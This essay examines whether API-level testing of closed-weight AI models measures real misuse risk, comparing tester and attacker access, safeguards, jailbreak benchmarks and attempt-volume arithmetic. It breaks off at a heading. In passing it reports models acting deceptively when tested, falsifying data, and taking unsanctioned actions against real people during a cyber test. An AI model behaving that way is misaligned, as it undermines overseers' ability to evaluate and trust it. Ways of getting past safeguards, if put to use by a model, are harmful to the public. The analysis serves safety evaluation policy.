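# Whether API-level testing measures the risk that matters for closed-weight AI models

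## Closed models and the access that outside testers get

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners. Other people use the model through a product such as a chat website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed-weight models. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

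Developers let outside organisations test closed models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before release. Most of this is API-level testing, in which testers send inputs through an interface and read the outputs without seeing what happens in between. Some people think this is the right test. Their argument, the equivalence claim, is that a malicious customer faces the same interface and protections as the testers, so attackers cannot draw out anything that testers cannot. Critics reply that some attackers don't use the API, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without it. How far the claim holds depends first on which system the testers could access, and two testers with "API access" to the same weights may be testing quite different systems.

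### The model and the system around it

A language model uses its weights to calculate, from the text it is given, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Customers never use the model on its own. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers and block some of them. The developer also monitors for suspicious patterns of use and sets account rules that determine who may use which model and who loses access. These layers are safeguards, as is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the only safeguard built into the weights.

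The outer layers can matter a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with them in September, describes the two as configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and goes to vetted individuals and organisations. When a Fable user asks for something related to hacking, a probe that reads the model's internal activity flags the conversation and passes it to a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the flagged request. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt also measurably improved the handling of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)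 describes the same split between Fable and Mythos in version 5.2.

Other developers build such layers too. OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. The monitoring checks for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by the model that go against its developer's intentions.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether a user can get the deployed system to do it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, treats safeguards as a separate test area alongside misuse and autonomy. But it also lists breaking safeguards as one method of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Testers may therefore attack the same filter either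 to test the safeguard or to measure the model's capability, and a failure means something different in each case.

In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model receives a flawed build of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write a working exploit. If a tester sends one of these tasks to Fable 5.1 and gets back nothing that works, the result is reassuring about what an ordinary customer can get from Fable, at least with that wording of the request. But the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the model can write exploits, because the classifier has probably fired and Opus 4.8 has done the work. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable, did far better when Anthropic ran the benchmark with safeguards off. It captured an average of 11.8 of 16 possible flags per attempt, on a scale that runs from triggering a crash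 to executing arbitrary code. Anthropic's classifiers fired so consistently on its cyber tests that the company reported no separate capability scores for Fable.

Fable's fallback to an older model is at least documented. More often, a tester gets a vague or useless answer and has to work out whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following its refusal training. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say it helps to see the system prompt, which may contain a safety constraint that explains the failure, and the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. They also warn that developers who report only results with the safeguards on make a system look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

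The opposite mistake is to treat a score with safeguards off as a measure of what the public can get. Anthropic distinguished between the two in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, where it judged that the "unsafeguarded" model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That judgment concerns the weights, and safeguard tests are needed to show whether a customer of Fable 5, the general-release configuration, could get the same help.

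A capability test is best run on a helpful-only version of a model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, although Anthropic's wording can suggest that it is. In one passage of the 5.1 card, the company says Mythos has "no safeguards". Elsewhere it describes Mythos as having "more permissive" safeguards, finds that it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and reports a result for a separate helpful-only variant. The phrase "safeguards off" in a test report may therefore mean only that the filters were off. The model may still have had its refusal training, which can lower a capability score.

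### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes testers' access to a model using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester designs inputs and analyses outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities (the probability the model assigned to each token, on a log scale) or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). White-box access is unrestricted. The tester can inspect the weights, all the activations and the gradients (how a small change in each weight would affect the model's output or error), and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The paper adds a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training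 data and the results of the developer's own tests.

The boundaries between access levels are somewhat blurry. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, and call it white-box only when the tester also chooses the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Their definition of black-box access matters more for the equivalence claim. It includes helpful-only versions, snapshots from earlier in training, the raw chain of thought, and a switch that turns the classifiers off. All of these still limit the tester to inputs and outputs, but an ordinary customer gets very little of this access.

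An API can also give testers much more than text. A developer could let them request the activations for a given prompt, or submit examples for fine-tuning, and run the computation on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call the fullest form of this "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can indirectly run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, it permits everything that white-box access permits, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, except taking the weights away, though they class it as a very light grey box. Some of this access already exists. OpenAI, for example, has in the past offered fine-tuning on custom data and a view of log-probabilities. Because a test run through an API may use this kind of access, the term "API-level testing" is best kept for tests that used only inputs and outputs.

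### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues developed a taxonomy of access to address this gap. It separates three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. They combine the three aspects into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

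| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, classifier responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, outline of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests, deployment settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
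| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the researchers' reading of the Code, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation. They relied on public information about what companies provide. As defined, AL1 and AL2 differ mostly in model access, and their entries for training data and safeguards are the same. The researchers also argue that one aspect of access cannot replace another. For example, a tester with the entire training set may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that white-box methods would find more easily.

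They judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, while as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Even AL1, the lowest level, requires more than the customer's API, so a test that used only the public product would not meet it, however good it was as a test of safeguards.

### What testers of the 2026 models received

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compiled what each company had disclosed about outside testing. Access for testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 ranged from the standard API with its filters on to a helpful-only or base model with no filters. Google DeepMind had given unnamed testers Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving helpful-only or base-model access. All of this is black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define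 it. The institute recorded no outside tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The most regular public accounts for 2026 come from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on long, difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and found that these tasks were too few or too easy to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. By September, however, METR (2026) had assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning. METR also used another source that it was not free to disclose.

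METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for a similar length of time later that month and ran five tasks. For Mythos 5.2, the newest of the series, METR (2026) again had API access and some information from Anthropic. It refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it saw much more internal material. Anthropic could review and edit the three later summaries before METR signed off on them.

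METR's test of Mythos 5.1 was black-box under the taxonomy, and METR had half of AL1's minimum time. It received much more information on internal results than the brief statements that AL1 requires. METR does not specify, in the text that Anthropic reprints in the system card, whether it had a helpful-only version, though Anthropic writes in the same card that outside evaluators test its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The version may not have mattered much for METR's purpose, because METR wanted to know whether the models could automate AI research, which they are not particularly trained to refuse. That question is also mainly about what happens inside an AI company, so a comparison with malicious customers has little bearing on it.

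UK AISI's work is closer to the threat that the equivalence claim describes, and its testers had more access than customers do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities with the safeguards of the general-release models disabled. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a blog post that quotes the institute's August report, adds that the institute had switched off developers' cyber classifiers for runs that also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These details became public because the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet in some of the runs. The details show that the exercise was a capability test. If the models had failed at the hacking task, the failure would have been evidence about the models, because no cyber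 filter could have caused it.

The US government's counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Future of Life Institute, CAISI tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities in 2025, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe unusually rich access for testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, the scores those classifiers assigned, and details of the safeguards' architecture and known vulnerabilities, most of which an attacker would have to guess.

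Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received a pre-release snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo and UK AISI were among the testers of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Their results, as reported in Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, concern falsified data and actions outside the scope of a task. These results show what the model does without being told to, but they don't measure its peak ability or the strength of its filters.

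Much of this access is voluntary, so a developer can withhold it. UK AISI ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 5 for the system card that Anthropic published in July. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that in September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1 while similar American organisations got access. A British government spokesperson responded that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. By November, Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5.2 with a section on the institute's tests (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

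## The argument that API testing matches the threat

In its strongest form, the equivalence claim, that attackers can draw out nothing that testers cannot, needs five premises:

1. The harm of concern comes from outside users.
2. Those users reach the model only by prompting it.
3. Testers have at least the access that attackers have.
4. Testers search at least as well as attackers will.
5. The result stays valid for as long as the model matters.

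If all five hold, it doesn't matter that testers miss some of what the model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can exploit 60% of a set of software flaws after specialised fine-tuning, but only 20% under the best possible prompting. Testers who can only prompt will never report more than 20%. This is their shared ceiling, the limit on what any tester can draw out when all testers have the same access. The 20% figure badly understates what the model can do, but attackers who can only prompt can't exceed it either.

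The argument also fits into a chain of inequalities. Let A be the most harmful help that any attacker will draw out of the model, T the most that testers draw out, C the ceiling for anyone who can only prompt, and W the most that somebody with the weights could get. For testers with the same access as attackers, the claim is:

A ≤ T ≤ C ≤ W

The testers know T but not C or W, and they don't need to know those if A ≤ T. By definition, T ≤ C, because prompt-only testers cannot exceed the prompt-only ceiling, and C ≤ W, because anyone with the weights can also prompt. Only A ≤ T could be false, and equal access does not guarantee it. If testers stop well short of C, a more patient attacker with the same access can still exceed T, so the claim needs premise 4 as well as premise 3.

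Critics dispute every premise. They object to premise 1 because harm can start with a company's own staff or with the model itself. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently once deployed. Premise 2 fails if customers can fine-tune the model, thieves take the weights, the developer later releases them, or a rival copies the model's abilities through the API. Premise 3 can fail for practical reasons. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share a single rate-limited endpoint with other testers and soon hit its usage caps. Critics of premise 4 argue that testers with deeper access find weaknesses that prompting alone misses, including some that a prompt can exploit. Premise 5 may no longer hold once elicitation methods improve. UK AISI describes a testing schedule that includes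 new rounds when outside research lets users draw more out of a model, or when a developer opens a fine-tuning API.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because it can be part of the definition of a closed-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines closed-weight models as those that "can only be accessed through API or similar means". That describes the access the developer intends, which is accurate for customers but not for someone who steals the weights. The premise does not hold for open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that attackers can work directly on the weights of these models, largely without the safeguards that surround a deployed model.

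### The EU Code and OpenAI's framework

The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of the idea that a test should match the attacker. Appendix 3.2 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps).

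Although the rule about misuse actors is close to premise 4 when read alone, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets it as a minimum. The main duty in Appendix 3.2 is to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of testers drawing out too little and of the model deceiving them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The techniques listed there include fine-tuning, as well as prompts, tools and extra computing time. The Code's glossary defines elicitation by the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and does not restrict this to what a customer could attain.

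The Code also doesn't specify who the misuse actor is or whether that actor has only API access. Both depend on the risk scenario, which the developer has to write. Appendix 1.3.3 lists vulnerability to theft, vulnerability to guardrail removal, and the release strategy as separate possible sources of risk. Testers have to match the attacker in the scenario, so if it features a thief, they would have to match what a thief can do with the weights, including fine-tuning. Appendix 3.4 calls for giving evaluation teams access to activations and gradients where appropriate, as well as the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

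According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also comply with the AI Act without signing the Code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to start only in August 2026.

Companies' reports give some evidence of how hard they search. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight companies' reports on their leading models with Appendix 3.2. It found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have done work that they did not report. Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks. OpenAI reported scores that count a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic revised its prompts after analysing failures in tests related to weapons of mass destruction.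 These methods are sensible, but an attacker with a subscription can also try something 50 times, so premise 4 requires companies to search at least this hard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company tests models for severe risks before deployment, describes a more specific attacker. It says capability tests should approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also tailors the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release.

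The example suggests that OpenAI sees less need to fine-tune a model it plans to keep closed. This view relies on premise 2, an assumption for which the framework contains no argument. In another respect, the test is stricter than the equivalence claim requires. Because the tested model almost never refuses, the simulated adversary effectively starts with a near-perfect jailbreak, so the capability result doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's testers are as good at jailbreaking as real attackers.

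OpenAI rejects premise 5. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, repeats this position and leaves the older framework in force. Under the older framework, opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights can also trigger a new assessment.

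The *Preparedness Framework* covers more than malicious users. It calls for separate safeguards against a misaligned model that causes harm by itself, and it uses separate threat models for security. In its AI self-improvement category, a model reaches the lower of two thresholds when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable engineering assistant would. At that threshold, OpenAI requires security controls but no safeguards against misuse. The concern is how fast the company's own research might go, which has little to do with hostile customers.

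### Who argues for the claim

The closest thing to a published defence of API testing comes from the data company Scale AI. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should copy what real attackers can do. They criticise a standard set-up from research on image classifiers, in which the attacker may change an image only very slightly but often has the model's weights. They write that in practice attackers face no such limit, and that members of the public "often only have black-box model access".

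Proponents argue that a realistic test should match what an attacker could do. A test of a closed model should therefore limit the number of queries, because the developer can fix the weakness or ban the attacker's account. If the attacker holds the weights, the test should include fine-tuning, since a few rounds are generally enough to break the safeguards.

This is a direct argument for matching access, and for ordinary users it supports premise 2. It works well for its purpose of deciding which attacks on safeguards deserve researchers' time, but it does not establish the equivalence claim. The word "often" allows for attackers with more access, and Wang and colleagues treat the security of the weights as a separate consideration. They also accept that white-box red teaming might help a developer make an API model more robust.

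Google made a similar-sounding claim in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act. It said there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call it unsubstantiated. Google was also talking about performance and didn't mention attackers. And a neural network's source code mostly describes how to train and run it, while its weights determine what it does. So even if Google was right about source code, an auditor with only inputs and outputs could still miss what an attacker would do with the weights.

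The principle that tests should match the attacker can equally support the critics. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, says that the access auditors need depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination by an application. For malicious use of advanced models, the agency quotes a comment from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which wanted auditors to be able to simulate an attacker who had stolen the model's architecture and parameters. ARC and the Scale AI researchers both want tests to match the attacker, but they have different attackers in mind, and testing the model cannot show which is more likely.

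### Tests that assume the attacker can only prompt

Other researchers take the attacker's limits as given. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test in October 2026. In the test, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sends one text prompt and receives one answer. The attacker cannot continue the conversation and has no access to the weights, the system prompt or anything else behind the interface.

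Maple and colleagues tested eight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They sent each request first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The researchers caution that this could reflect real robustness, errors by the automated judges, or models that failed to understand the rewritten prompts.

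All eight systems are open-weight, so a real attacker could download any of them and fine-tune away the refusals, an attack that a prompt-only test doesn't cover. The researchers present the prompt-only attacker as the scope of this release and don't argue that other attackers matter less, so the benchmark is no evidence for premise 2. It also falls short of what premise 4 requires, because MLCommons used only existing jailbreak techniques and left out attacks that take several turns. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation, which any customer can try.

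*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses premise 4 more carefully in setting out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk acceptably low. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red team members try to get them answered. For each member, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. It adjusts the curves for safeguards that it assesses separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend. Premise 4 can then be a matter of degree, because the test estimates how many hours of work it takes to get a harmful answer. The developer still has to assume that the time the red team needs is a fair guide to the time an attacker would need.

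In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that a bad actor might put in much more effort than its red team, so it compensates by giving the team advantages that attackers lack. Team members might have full knowledge of the safeguards, for example, or face looser ones. This seems a reasonable trade, though nobody knows how much extra access makes up for how much missing effort. Google DeepMind itself says that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of getting at a dangerous capability to overall risk.

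### Adding up the routes

An estimate of overall risk also has to include attackers who never touch the API. A route is a way for a harmful actor to use a model. The five routes here are ordinary API use, customer fine-tuning, stolen weights, inside access, and a later release or copy. Total expected harm, H, is a sum over them:

H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄ + p₅h₅

Each p is the chance that the route opens while the model still matters, and each h is the expected harm if it does. To avoid double counting, h should include only the harm the route adds, since someone who steals the weights might otherwise have used the API.

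Premises 1 and 2 imply that every term after the first is close to zero. Premises 3 and 4 imply that a test can put an upper limit on h₁, the harm from ordinary API use, and premise 5 implies that this limit stays valid.

A small chance of theft is enough to undermine this argument. Suppose the API is certain to be open and its misuse would cause 1 unit of harm, while misuse of stolen weights would cause 100. A 1% chance of theft would then make the expected harm from the two routes equal. The table varies this example, using only invented numbers and leaving out the other three routes.

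| Case | Expected harm through the API | Expected harm through theft | Total | API share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance of theft | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1% chance of theft | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 1% chance of theft, API safeguards ten times as effective | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 9% |

With a 0.1% chance of theft, an estimate based only on the API would be roughly right about total expected harm. In the last case, the developer has made its safeguards much better, and an API test would correctly show a 90% fall in misuse through the API. Total expected harm would fall by only 45%, because those safeguards don't restrict someone who has stolen the model. Good safeguards therefore make API results a worse guide to total expected harm.

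The 100 to 1 ratio is the most disputable part of the example. A thief can remove the refusal training and has no account for the developer to ban, which raises the ratio. But if the API has hardly any working safeguards, stealing the weights benefits an attacker much less. The ratio also matters less for a weak model, because h is small on every route and a wrong guess about theft has minor consequences. This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that black-box access may be enough for models of low systemic risk.

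A developer can still learn something about the other routes from API-level tests, but mainly when testers find a danger. If they get a working exploit by prompting the model with its filters off, a thief could get one too, and the estimate of h should rise for theft as well as for API use. If they get nothing, that is evidence mainly about attackers who can only prompt, because a thief could fine-tune the model and try again.

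## How a tester's access differs from an attacker's

Premise 3 requires testers to have at least as much access as attackers. In some respects they have less, because they get only days or weeks with a model and a small team can make only so many attempts. A test can therefore miss something that attackers find later. In other respects testers have more access, because developers give them versions with the filters off and don't ban them for asking about weapons. Testing under those conditions can make the public product look more dangerous than it is.

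### Days for testers, months for attackers

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Most other published durations are short too. The first six rows below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1.

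| Model | Released | Tester | Length of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

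These periods may not be typical, since many companies don't publish how long outside testers had. Some tests ran longer. The Future of Life Institute recorded that the longest test lasted three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4, though the xAI figure comes from the company's own survey answer. The table shows no clear trend, but some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were given far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

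Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new methods, build software around the model for a particular task, or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. For example, Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

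A test understates the danger because testers have less time than attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and its successor on November 9, so even an attacker interested only in the newest Fable had almost ten weeks.

Giving testers more time before release creates another problem, because they start on an earlier version of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the 20 business days that the test results no longer apply to the released version. The test understates the danger if the developer later improves the model's skills, and may overstate it if the developer adds refusal training. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 both early versions and the final candidates for launch, which avoids much of this problem.

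OpenAI has also said it will let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Access at that stage could give testers months to develop their methods, but they would still need to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

### Quotas, money and goodwill

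Rate limits for testers vary between companies. Axios reported that some testers share one capped endpoint. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they cap testers' requests too, but at higher quotas than paying customers get. Z.ai said it sets no limits. Attackers also face rate limits, so a quota makes a test understate the danger only if attackers can send more requests than the testers could, for example by using several accounts or taking longer.

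Some attackers also have more money than testers. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A state attacker can therefore try a model on problems that a tester can't afford to include.

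Because access is mostly voluntary, testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes short testing periods and limited API access to this dependence. The dependence could also make testers more cautious about what they publish, though that is harder to show.

### The arithmetic of volume

Even if testers and attackers had identical access, attackers could make far more attempts. Suppose each attempt to get a dangerous answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

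1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 6,700 | 49% | 0.67 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A team that makes 2,000 attempts will most likely find nothing and report that the safeguards held. If users then make 100,000 attempts, someone will almost certainly succeed. In the equivalence claim's notation, A is then greater than T.

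The second row is close to the size of a real test. Anthropic hired 10a Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the firm ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n. For 6,700 attempts, that is about 1 in 2,200, a rate at which 100,000 attempts would produce about 45 successes. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but a test of this size can't show that.

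One problem with the independence assumption is that attempts resemble each other. Suppose only 1 in 100 attack techniques works, and each of those succeeds 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 1 in 10,000. But a team that uses one technique 2,000 times has only about a 1% chance of finding a success, because it has probably picked a technique that never works. If it tries 20 techniques 100 times each, its chance rises to about 12%, still below the 18% in the table. The same applies to attackers. If 100,000 users all copy one technique from the internet, their number adds very little to the chance that any of them succeeds.

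Attackers also learn from each other, which the formula leaves out. Once someone publishes a technique that works, the next person's chance of success is much higher than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic takes this into account when it rates jailbreaks. Its four criteria are how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of it.

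Testers' greater skill is probably the best reply to the argument that attackers make far more attempts. If expert testers succeeded 50 times as often per attempt as ordinary users, to use an invented figure, 2,000 of their attempts would produce as many successes as 100,000 by users. A gap that large could well exist for tasks on which most users wouldn't know where to begin. Also, only serious attempts at the same harmful task count towards the 100,000, and these are a tiny part of all traffic. But a state's hackers may be as skilled as the testers.

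It is often unclear what counts as an attempt. Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Many of these requests were part of longer efforts at a single task, so the number of independent attempts must have been much smaller.

Developers can partly close the gap in numbers by automating attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a helpful-only model acts as the attacker and can call the target model up to 400 times. It learns when a request has triggered a block, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Such a test is easy to repeat thousands of times, but every run uses the same attacking model, so the runs probably all miss the same kinds of attack.

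### Testers with more access than customers

Tests run on a helpful-only version, or with the filters off, overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the model, at least until somebody finds a jailbreak. Testers who can see the model's reasoning can also tell whether it misread the task or ran out of approaches to try, and change the prompt accordingly, while a customer who sees only the final answer has to guess.

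Some testers may soon get much more access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Even so, these assessors are in a very different position from a subscriber, so their findings won't mainly be about what customers can do.

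Testers also get more privacy than customers. The EU Code bars companies from storing or analysing what testers send and receive unless the testers agree. Anthropic's outside testers have used API settings under which the company keeps no content, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep its testers' content unless they agree to share it. This protects the testers' methods and makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass their tests. But it also means the tests probably leave out any safeguard that works by reviewing an account's history.

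### Monitoring, bans and patches

Customers who attack a model risk being caught. A developer can suspend an account after suspicious requests, and identity checks make it harder to open another. Testers can usually continue after a blocked request without consequences.

The effect of bans depends on whether the threat is one determined person or many people. Suppose again that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and that the developer bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker with one account has a 0.2% chance of success, compared with 18% for testers who can make 2,000 attempts. The test overstates this attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 90. To make 10,000 attempts, the attacker would need 500 accounts, which is expensive if each one requires a convincing identity.

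Even if bans limit each user to 20 attempts, 5,000 users can make 100,000 attempts between them, and one will almost certainly succeed. Bans are therefore much better at stopping a particular group with a plan than at preventing all misuse. If the harm requires rare skills or equipment as well as the model's answer, the developer should worry mostly about the particular group, and the test overstates the risk. The test understates the risk if any user could do damage with the answer, because the total number of users then matters more.

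Governments can also change who has access. ITPro reports that in June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export restrictions that effectively banned foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. While the restrictions lasted, an attacker abroad had to get around them before trying any prompts.

Developers also change safeguards after testing. If testers report a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before launch, the test describes a weakness that customers will never be able to use. Anthropic tests its safeguards partly to find and patch such weaknesses. But developers can also loosen safeguards. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic adjusted the filters to block harmless work less often. Someone who relied on a test of Fable 5's filters would therefore underestimate what Fable 5.1 will do in this area.

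### Vetted customers

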